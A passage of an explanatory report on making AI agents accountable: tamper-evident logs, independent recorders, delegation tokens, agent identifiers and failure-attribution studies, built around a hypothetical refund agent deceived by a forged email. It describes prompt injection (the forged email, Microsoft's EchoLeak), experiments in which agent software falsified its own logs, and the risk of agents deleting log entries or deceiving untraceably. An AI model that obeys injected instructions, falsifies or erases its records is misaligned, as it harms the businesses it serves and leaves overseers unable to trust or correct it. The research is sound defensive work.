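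A forger who controls the whole log can defeat this method by recalculating every later hash as well. The chain 15, 90, 24 is consistent, and only someone who knows that the last hash used to be 3 can tell that it is wrong. The business therefore has to leave a copy of its latest hash with someone else. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that prevents overwriting or a public log, and Sharif suggests an independent time-stamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and likewise argues that a log entirely under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

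How often the business lodges a hash also matters. Suppose the retailer's agent issues a refund every 90 seconds from ten in the evening, and the retailer sends the latest hash to its auditor at midnight. The auditor could then detect changes to the records of the first 80 refunds, but someone with control of the log could still rewrite the other 320 undetected until the retailer sends the next hash.

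Even with frequent outside copies, a hash chain protects only what the software writes into it. A false entry still gets a valid hash, and an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines a hash chain with a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made a coding agent's software falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check.

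### Why the recorder must be out of the agent's reach

The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, could falsify the log in that experiment because it also wrote the log. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the harness. Two AI models from different companies reached this conclusion by reading the source code, but no person checked this particular finding.

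Records can be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. One widely used harness accepts only one tool request at a time. When the model made several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of the harness's 28 records appeared complete but lacked requests the model had made, for this or a similar reason.

Deliberate interference is also a danger if the agent can reach its own log. The forged warehouse email could have ended with an instruction to delete the night's entries. Bengio suspects that training can reward deception that leaves no trace, which would be another reason to keep the log away from the agent. At a minimum, none of the agent's tools or passwords should allow it to change or delete entries.

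Careful reading is a poor substitute for this separation. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anything had changed. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A second, independent record worked much better. The researchers placed a recorder outside the harness, where it logged every exchange with the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. They then compared the two records. Anything missing from the agent's log was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or a change. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the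 method assumes that the company running the recorder is honest. In these runs, however, the model supplier's own copies of all 708 exchanges matched the outside record exactly.

The retailer already has an independent list of refunds, kept by its payment company. The refunds in the agent's log should match that list one for one. A refund that appears only on the payment company's list could mean that the log is incomplete or that somebody else used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would help the retailer tell which.

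Zhao proves a more general point about what a log can establish. Suppose the retailer claims that every refund in April was within a limit that a manager had approved. One unapproved refund is enough to refute this, as long as the record of approvals is complete. But the agent's log alone can't confirm the claim, because the log would be identical if the agent had also made an unapproved refund that its software failed to record. A hash chain doesn't help, because it would cover the same entries in both cases. The payment company's list would include the missing refund. The proof assumes that this list is accurate, which is plausible for a bank or payment company with no stake in the dispute.

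### Who should keep records, and in how much detail

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), written before agents were common in business, defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It examines three ways to increase it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can work without storing anything, but it catches only problems that somebody can recognise immediately. For example, the paper describes an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates for a company over a long period. Each decision may look reasonable, and a bias may become visible only when somebody compares hundreds of them. That comparison requires logs, possibly long after the company has retired the agent.

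Chan and colleagues want both deployers and the companies that provide tools to keep logs. A deployer can see all of its agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a tool provider such as a payment company sees only the payment requests. The deployer's log is therefore better for explaining the agent's behaviour, while the payment company's may show the consequences more clearly. The researchers suggest that the level of detail should rise with the risk, from summaries or samples to a complete record. They do not recommend immediate adoption, because they think the effects on privacy and the concentration of power need more study.

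Chan and colleagues' proposal is hardest to apply to people who run agents on their own computers, because there is no separate deployer to keep a log. They suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents that lack certain safeguards, or that cloud companies could require safeguards from customers who run agents on a large scale. Either measure would cover some of these agents. But it would also give a few large companies the power to observe their customers and decide which agents people may use, which is hard to justify for records of something as minor as holiday bookings.

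*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need from these logs. Companies would include redacted logs and exact software versions in an incident report, and keep fuller records to share with investigators on request. These would cover errors and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after its use.

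Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices described the attack but left out the information needed to establish why the assistant complied. It might have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it might have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults could require different fixes, so outsiders cannot fully judge Microsoft's fix.

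An agent may also pass work to agents at other companies. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Kühlewind and Birkholz would have the user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part under a shared identifier, so that someone could compare the request at each step and find out which agent made the mistake. The design would make it harder for any one company to control the account of what happened, but it works only if competing companies agree on a common format.

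### Technical standards

Companies were still waiting for that agreement in autumn 2026. ISO/IEC's planned international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems of all kinds. It had reached its final draft by September. A European standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), and Zhao found it awaiting approval at the end of September. Both standards are meant to support the logging duty in the EU's AI Act, as Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

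The IETF proposals are more specific to agents but less settled. Sharif's format requires twelve fields, including the agent's version, the action, its outcome and the previous entry's hash. The version of the underlying model is optional, so a company could change models without recording the change in its log. Sharif, Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote their proposals as individuals. Such drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and no company has to follow them.

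A business can prepare before a standard is finished by deciding what it will need to prove. Zhao recommends fixing four things before anyone looks at the records: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the question (including who writes them) and the rule for deciding. "Our refund agent is safe" specifies none of these. The retailer could instead claim that every refund its agent made in April was for an order that the warehouse database listed as lost at the time. It would check this by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the database, and one exception would refute the claim. Writing out the claim would probably also have prevented the fraud, because the retailer would have noticed that its agent never consulted the database.

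### Personal data, secrets and storage

A trail detailed enough to explain an agent's actions also contains a lot of information about people. Navaie, in *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, imagines an agent that manages a home's heating, blinds and car charger without cameras or microphones. Its logs still gradually become a profile of the household's routines. Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that once agents carry out much of people's daily business, information about the agents is almost the same as information about their users. Governments or companies could use this information for surveillance.

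Businesses also worry about their own secrets, since a log may contain contracts, prices and computer code. Some AI companies therefore offer to store nothing by default for approved customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who qualifies. A business could reduce the conflict between secrecy and investigation by keeping the log itself, provided that an outsider holds the hashes. Any log also puts in one place information that a thief would otherwise have to collect from many. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's guidance for agents, which treats logs as a target for attackers that needs its own protection.

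Data protection authorities have begun to address these problems. On 20 July 2026, France's CNIL and the country's AI and Digital Council published a note on agents. The note considers where agents might strain the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and identifies legal and technical measures that might help, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. It is exploratory and does not announce further guidance, so a business cannot treat it as a settled rule on what to log. The UK's ICO and Spain's authority have also commented on agents.

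One remedy is to collect less. Navaie would label all the data from a task with the same number, so that a single command could delete it everywhere, and keep a separate audit trail of only the essential facts about each event. This suits a home's heating, but in the refund case a list of times, tools and results would have left out the forged email, which could have ruined the investigation. The retailer could adjust the rule to the risk by keeping every message that leads to a payment and deleting the rest after a month.

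Another remedy is to limit what each reader can see. Chan and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, records without names and records that identify people, and they would give each reader the least detail that serves a legitimate purpose. For example, a shop manager could see the nightly total, and an auditor could see individual refunds under customer numbers. An investigator would have to justify asking for names and addresses. This protects people only if someone independent judges such requests, and Chan and colleagues suggest a third party for the most sensitive ones.

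Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so designers keep sensitive content outside it to allow deletion. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the content and the outcome of each decision, while the content itself is stored separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and an examiner can see that the agent made a refund, but not what the customer wrote. However, a hash can reveal information that is easy to guess. Someone with a list of a shop's customers could hash each email address and look for a match in the log. Adding a random number to each address before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

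Storage is a weaker objection. The outside record that Dai and colleagues tested needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, and 2.78 times in the form they used. Sharif recommends at most 64 kilobytes per entry. Even with three entries of that size for each refund, a company handling 10,000 refunds a day would produce about 1.9 gigabytes a day, or 700 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Paying people to protect and read the records will usually cost more than storing them.

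Deciding how long to keep the records is harder, because each extra month gives investigators more evidence but also gives thieves more to steal. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI company Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. A retailer that relied on the 30-day copy would have no record to check if a customer complained after two months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. Ezell and colleagues would set a default period and extend it for investigations and for riskier uses, such as making purchases or giving financial advice. The retailer should keep the refund agent's records for at least as long as customers and banks can dispute a payment. It should keep the March entry until the limit no longer applies and the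 last refund made under it can no longer be disputed.

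## How an agent is linked to the person it acts for

A complete and unaltered log can still contain the wrong name. If the retailer had hurriedly set up its refund agent with a clerk's login, the payment system would attribute all 400 fraudulent refunds to her. A hash chain would preserve the error, and the payment company's independent list would repeat it because the company saw the same login. The clerk would have to show that she was off work when the refunds were issued.

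Such shortcuts are tempting because most companies built their access systems for people. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) says these systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may run briefly, update itself and act for many users at once. Another shortcut is to let the agent use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that works through an existing service account with broad permissions. After two weeks, auditors find orders that break company policy, contract renewals at outdated prices and altered bank details for suppliers. Unlike the clerk's login, which would lead investigators to the wrong person, this account would not lead them to anyone, because the agent has no named sponsor.

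### Impersonation and delegated authority

An agent that uses a person's login impersonates her, even if she agreed to it, because its actions appear to the service as hers. An agent with delegated authority has its own identity and presents a grant of permission from the person it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted the action.

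They illustrate the problem with a doctor whose agent logs in to an online clinic under the doctor's name. The clinic's software treats the agent as the doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard note that it did not use all the available information. The doctor overlooks the note. If the agent had declared its limitations, the clinic could have asked a person to review the video. Delegation can therefore prevent some mistakes as well as help to trace them, provided the service acts on the information it receives.

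The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

### Identifying the agent and identifying its principal

An agent identifier distinguishes one agent from another, but it doesn't necessarily reveal whom the agent works for. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for the additional step of checking the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions. They compare this to number plates, which registries link to drivers. Only some people can look up the driver's name, though anyone can see the plate.

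The word "agent" is ambiguous. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco discussed how loosely existing protocols distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. In the refund case, a record could identify any of the following.

| Identified | In the refund case | Why it helps |
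|---|---|---|
| The software | Refund agent 2.3 | Its provider can warn every shop that uses it |
| The instance, or running copy | The copy at work in this shop on 14 April | The payment company can block this copy without affecting other shops |
| The principal | The retailer | Customers and banks know where to complain |
| The person who granted the authority | The head of customer service | An investigator can ask her why there was no limit per night |

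In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues argue for identifying each instance of an AI system, because two copies of the same software can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. A user account is too coarse for this because it covers all of one user's agents, and an access token for one service doesn't identify the same agent at another. Chan and colleagues would attach to each identifier a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or that it created.

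Chan and colleagues describe several hypothetical cases, including one in which the links between agents would help police trace a criminal. The criminal tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies. Each sub-agent calls victims through a telephone service, which records the sub-agent's identifier with the call. After victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the criminal. They concede that police might also trace the criminal through internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time.

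A business doesn't always need to know the principal's name. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who gave it, and that a service can't learn much about whether to allow a request from knowing which software is making it. For example, the payment company needs to know that the retailer has authorised a refund, but it doesn't particularly need the manager's name unless something goes wrong.

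### How a delegation works

South and colleagues base their design on two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a traveller give a calendar app access to an airline booking without handing over a password. OpenID Connect lets one company confirm a user's identity to another, as when somebody logs in to a shop with a Google account. The design uses three small signed files called tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a new delegation token links the two.

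The signer computes the delegation token's signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the secret key and that nobody has changed the token since.

With such a system, the night of 14 April might have gone like this:

1. The head of customer service proves her identity to an identity provider, a service that vouches for users, and registers the refund agent there.
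2. She signs a grant that allows this agent to refund lost orders, up to $50 per order and $1,000 in total, until eight the next morning. The grant includes a web address where others can check whether she has revoked it.
3. At ten in the evening, the agent asks the payment company for a refund of $45 and attaches the grant.
4. The payment company checks the signature, both identities, the expiry time, the limits and whether the grant is still valid. It pays the refund and adds $45 to a running total.
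5. After 22 refunds the total is $990. The payment company rejects the next request, which would bring it to $1,035.

The retailer loses the same $990 as it would with a nightly cap in its own software. But the payment company's cap would still apply if an intruder took over the retailer's computers and switched off the retailer's own cap. This protection depends on the payment company's willingness to keep a running total, because a signed file can't keep one.

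The condition that the orders must be lost is harder to enforce because the payment company can't see the warehouse database. It would have to rely on the agent, which had accepted the forged email. The retailer could fix this by having the warehouse sign a short statement for each lost parcel, for the agent to attach to its request.

Most people would rather write "deal with refund requests" than a list of formal rules, but South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They suggest that an AI model should translate the user's instructions into rules that conventional software can enforce, and that the user should then correct and approve them. Since nobody can list every task an agent might attempt, the rules would mainly cover resources, such as files, databases and websites, which would limit the damage a deceived agent could do. Such rules work well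 for protecting customers' medical records, for example, because a refund agent never needs to open them. They would have helped less against the fraud, in which the agent misused the one function it needed to do its job.

### Sub-agents and revocation

If the refund agent passes some of its work to a sub-agent, it can sign a second, narrower grant, which might cover ten particular orders, allow at most $450 and expire at eleven that evening. The sub-agent presents both grants, and the payment company allows only what both permit. Each step should only be able to narrow authority, according to the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026).

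Narrower grants can still add up to more than the original limit. If the agent creates three sub-agents and gives each a limit of $1,000, none of them has more authority than the agent, but together they could make 66 refunds worth $2,970. The payment company has to count all their refunds against the original $1,000, so it needs to know that their grants come from the same source.

Common tokens are poorly suited to linking an agent to the person it acts for. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket. According to the IETF draft, their scope is typically fixed from the start, and an outside company often can't verify from the token alone that a later grant stays within an earlier one, so it has to trust the token's issuer, with which it may have no agreement. *AI Identity*, a survey from April 2026, found no technical standard covering a delegation from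 start to finish.

A principal also has to be able to withdraw an agent's authority. Suppose the grant had no total limit, and the head of customer service noticed the fraud at midnight and revoked the grant after 80 refunds. If the payment company checked for revocation before every refund, the loss would stop at $3,600. If it checked once an hour, the agent could make up to 40 more refunds, worth $1,800. The retailer could also issue grants that expire after 15 minutes unless its own system renews them, which would limit the agent to about ten more refunds, worth $450. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends both short lifetimes and a check at every critical operation. Neither measure would stop the refunds until someone at the retailer noticed the fraud and withdrew the agent's authority.

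The coalition would also tie an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, so that an altered agent fails the check. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes adding a biometric check of the operator and a mathematical proof of which program is running, because holding a secret key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is intact. These measures could expose an impostor or a substituted program, but the refund agent would have passed them all because it was the right program working for the right retailer, even though its information was false.

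### Registries and standards under way

In late 2026, governments and standards bodies were still designing most of the systems for linking agents to the people they act for. On 4 November, the Singaporean member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national digital identity infrastructure for agents, including a registry where others could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau replied that the government supported her aims but would build on emerging industry standards first and then assess whether a national registry was necessary, AsiaOne reported.

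| Scheme | What it would register or check | Who is responsible | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector registry | Agents that government agencies deploy, and the officers responsible for them | GovTech, the government's technology agency | In development |
| National registry | Agents' identities and mandates | Undecided | Proposal |
| Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime | An agent's identity and authority before each transaction, with auditable records | The Monetary Authority of Singapore, with financial institutions and AI firms | In development |
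| Use of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book | Agents' identities across different platforms | IMDA, with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google | Exploratory |

GovTech's registry comes closest to what Bengio asked for, because it would pair each agent with a named officer. It is also much easier to build than a national registry, since the government employs the officers and can order its agencies to register their agents. A national registry would have to deal with agents whose owners have good reasons not to register them. Lau said that China, the United States and Estonia were also exploring trusted identities for agents.

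A small prototype registry already exists. *AICID* (2026) gives each AI system that contributes to scientific research a permanent number and a public profile page. The record lists the underlying model and its version, the human operator and the system's publications. Journals could ask for the number when they receive a paper. A public link to a named person suits science, where people generally want credit for their work, but it would suit a personal shopping agent much less.

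"Know Your Agent" would put the duty of identifying an agent on whoever deals with it. In The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026), the columnist John Thornhill takes the phrase from the Know Your Customer rules, which require banks to identify their customers to help prevent money laundering. He expects every individual and business to need something similar for agents. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike a bank customer, can get a new model overnight. A business may therefore learn more by checking the company behind the agent, then checking the agent's authority each time.

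In the United States, NIST is planning a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, how to bind it to a human's approval, and how to revoke its keys. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The project was still at the planning stage in November.

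The IETF has moved slowly too. In May, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested a session on how to trace delegation between agents. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan reports that a session of that name took place in San Francisco.

### Agents without identifiers

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and run an agent privately, and a criminal who does this is unlikely to give the agent an identifier voluntarily. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues argue that services can demand an identifier. A bank could require one before an agent moves a large sum, and a telephone company before an agent makes calls. To avoid shutting out honest people who run their own agents, they suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically issues security certificates to websites.

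This reply assumes that a service can recognise an agent, but an agent that passes for a person can log in as one. Chan and colleagues suggest "prove you are human" puzzles as a stopgap, though they expect AI systems to get better at solving them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes attracting agents to a separate entrance with simpler pages and fewer limits on speed. That incentive weakens as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

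A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that was discussing agent identity banned all agents from its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to an individual. The group's April minutes, W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), record the ban. An agent that writes from its owner's email address could break this rule unnoticed.

Banks have less of a problem because they identify all their customers. A bank can tell whose account a transfer came from without knowing whether a person or an agent requested it. Requiring identifiers is therefore more promising for payments than for email or discussion forums. NIST plans to start with an even easier case, agents inside companies, and to exclude agents from untrusted outside sources at first.

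### Stolen and borrowed credentials

A thief can use a stolen credential to pass off his own agent as somebody else's. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines to help organisations protect access tokens from attackers. Good delegation also limits what a thief can do. The clerk's password would let him do anything she can do until she changed it, whereas the grant for 14 April would let him refund at most $1,000 before eight in the morning. Engineers can also tie a token to a secret key on the agent's computer so that a copy is useless elsewhere, though this fails if the thief controls that computer.

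Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that investigators who rely too heavily on identifiers may accuse an innocent person who lacks the expertise to point out flaws in the system. They advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. Better technology should make false accusations rarer, but it may also make it harder for a falsely accused person to convince anybody that a signed record is wrong.

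Owners may also lend their credentials willingly. Chan and colleagues think some will hesitate, because a borrower could do lasting damage to the identifier's reputation. Narrow permissions also make lending less useful, since a borrower can't do much with a credential that only allows refunds for one shop's lost parcels. But an owner can instead use the credential themselves and pass on what they buy, like an adult who buys alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues accept that this is hard to track or prevent.

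### Privacy and anonymous use

Flanagan is most concerned about what identifiers could reveal about people. Airlines may know today that somebody looked at flights on their websites. An agent's instructions could reveal that the traveller has a particular medical condition and a limited budget, and is going to a job interview without telling her employer. None of the companies needs all of this information, but a common identifier could let them put it together.

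Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that identity binding could also endanger whistleblowers and people who have reason to fear for their safety. They respond that an identity can be bound to an agent without being made public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there is a legal reason, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions. Those rules matter because the intermediary's records would attract thieves and governments.

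Alternatively, an agent could reveal less about its user. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, signed statements from which a user can disclose only the relevant part. An agent could prove, for example, that a verified adult has authorised it to spend up to $200, without giving the adult's name. Such credentials don't always depend on a central identity provider, which could track where people's agents go. But companies have much more experience with OpenID Connect, including with revocation, and South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

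Privacy also conflicts with one of the main reasons for having identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* describes another case, in which an agent malfunctions and disrupts several websites at once. The websites all report the same identifier, so the deployer discovers the problem and can shut the agent down. But they could also use that identifier to combine what they know about the agent's owner. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to use a different identifier at each site, while the deployer keeps the list that connects them. The websites could still report a fault, but only the deployer could combine the reports. People would then have to trust the deployer with detailed information about their lives, which it may well already have.

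### Gatekeepers

Whoever issues or recognises identifiers can also decide which agents to exclude. If most services come to expect an identifier, people without one may have no practical choice but to get one and accept the loss of privacy. Some businesses would also profit from excluding agents. Flanagan mentions agents that compare prices and buy things without their users seeing an advertisement. A shop that makes money from advertisements could refuse such agents and call it a security measure.

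Certifiers may also do their job badly. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't.

Common standards and a choice of issuers would reduce these dangers. Tin and Lau both want to avoid "walled gardens", in which an agent works only on one company's platform. The Domain Name System is attractive because websites worldwide already share it. However, IMDA's partners in that project include some of the companies that would gain most from becoming gatekeepers, so the rules for joining deserve as much attention as the technology.

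### Identifiers only where the stakes are high

Many of these objections are weaker if services require identifiers only for consequential actions, and not for tasks such as comparing shoe prices. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move significant sums or contact people. Agents without identifiers could still use services, perhaps more slowly.

But a threshold for each transaction would have the same flaw as the retailer's limit per order, so the threshold has to apply to the total. To calculate that total, a service needs only an account number that links the transactions. The service could let people use an account under a pseudonym and ask for a verified identity only once the total exceeds, say, $1,000.

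The fraudster could get around this too, since he placed his 400 orders through accounts he controlled and could have kept each one below the threshold. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them through fake accounts. Checking every customer's legal identity might have stopped the retailer's fraudster, but thousands of honest people would have had to show identification to buy a $45 item. Proof of personhood, which confirms that an account belongs to a unique person without giving a name, would be much less intrusive. It would also let the retailer notice that one customer was claiming 400 lost parcels, provided he couldn't borrow other people's proofs.

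## What records can show after a failure

The retailer may still not know why it lost $18,000, even if the digital trail is complete and unaltered and has the right name on every entry. Tracing establishes what happened, in what order and with whose authority. Attribution identifies which component, decision or person caused the outcome. Explanation establishes why the agent acted as it did.

The retailer's log is enough to trace the failure from the blank nightly limit in March, through the forged email, to the 400 refunds in April.

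Responsibility for the loss is still unclear, because any of several changes would have prevented most of it. A more sceptical model might have rejected the email, the system provider could have connected the agent to the warehouse's database, and the head of customer service could have set a nightly cap. The log can't show which omission matters most, because that depends partly on what each person was supposed to do.

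The log also doesn't show why the model treated the email as genuine. The model may have failed to detect the sender's outside address, or detected it and still accepted the message. As with EchoLeak, the two faults could require different fixes.

### Experiments on attribution

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, so somebody has to search its log for the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer a question, for example by searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours finding the responsible agent and step, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30%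 of their judgments.

The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the run that results if one agent's action at one step is replaced with a correct action and the later steps adjust to it. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. The experts applied this test by reading the logs, without running the corrected versions.

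Zhang and colleagues then asked the AI model GPT-4o to find the same mistakes using three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy compared with about 21% for random guesses. Reading step by step worked best for naming the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guesses. In logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

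The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified which agent in one of the systems made decisive mistakes most often. A business with hundreds of failures may therefore learn which of its agents is least reliable, even if it can't trust the result for any single failure.

Work from 2026 has raised these scores considerably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried newer models on the 2025 dataset, Who&When. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shortened the model's input by first using a separate program to pick out the most suspicious fifth of the steps. Two other groups collected new failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept fuller logs in a dataset called TraceElephant, described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*,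 while Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) focused on much longer runs in *LongRCA Bench*. The table gives the best results, and the two figures in a row may come from different models.

| Test | Average length of a log | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 9 steps (short logs) or 29 (long logs) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, suspicious steps first | The same | 72.3% | 50.0% |
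| Who&When, newer models, short logs | 9 steps | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, newer models, long logs | 29 steps | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant | About 27 steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The figures for newer models on long logs seem to be based on only 28 failures, so one more correct answer would have added almost four percentage points. The 51.1% on LongRCA Bench is only 10.8 percentage points above the 40.3% that always naming the role that fails most often in each type of task would have scored. That test used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and stronger models may do better.

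Long logs are hard to analyze partly because an early mistake can remain uncorrected through many later checks. In one of the LongRCA runs, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights. Other agents reviewed the budget and corrected a different sum but left the room price unchanged. Half of the runs in the collection continued for at least 48 steps after the original mistake.

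Scores can be much higher when researchers plant the mistakes themselves. The creators of the Who&When Pro dataset inserted one error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of every failure, as *ReCast* (2026) describes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of these cases, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

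Part of the gap is due to length, since the natural logs had about 27 steps each and the logs with planted errors had about six. Duan and colleagues' program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. But it works by comparing words and sequences of letters, so its success on planted errors may mean that they are recognisable by their wording. A company that sells a tool for finding the causes of failures should have to disclose which kind of failure it was tested on.

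### When experts disagree about the cause

Scores are low partly because only one answer counts as right. When two people independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in only 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart.

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures can reasonably be attributed in several ways. They asked three experts to examine 289 runs and found that the experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an expert who thinks an agent should search the web first will blame it for starting with code, while an expert who accepts either approach will look for a later mistake. When the researchers asked an AI model the same question several times, its answers matched the views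 of different experts.

One proposal, from In and colleagues, is to rank steps by how many experts blame them. This is sensible for a business that wants to improve its agent, because the business can fix all the steps near the top. The ranking is less helpful when somebody has to decide which of two companies caused a loss.

Researchers also define causes differently, so two teams can read the same log and blame different agents. Suppose the retailer had a second agent to check refunds against the warehouse database, and this agent approved all 400 without checking. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule, the refund agent caused the loss, because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the failure was still recoverable until that agent skipped its check.

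An investigator using either rule would look for the cause only among the steps of a single run. Only agents are candidates, so the investigator would name an agent and could not name the head of customer service, who left the nightly limit blank six weeks before the run began.

### Missing evidence

Gaps in a log make attribution less accurate and can also bias it. Chen and colleagues compared full logs with logs that recorded the agents' outputs but not the information they received. With full logs, an AI model identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. They also judged that people could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, whose logs contain only outputs.

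The bias can disadvantage the model developer. Several layers of software often sit between the model and a tool, and any of them may alter a request. If one of them cut the last digit off an order number, for instance, the log might show a correct request from the model and a refund on the wrong order. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures, and human reviewers traced 56 of them to this software. An AI model that read the logs attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model, so it was wrong about at least 51. The logs did not show what each layer had received. A record made at the tool's end would help, much as the payment company's list helps to check the retailer's.

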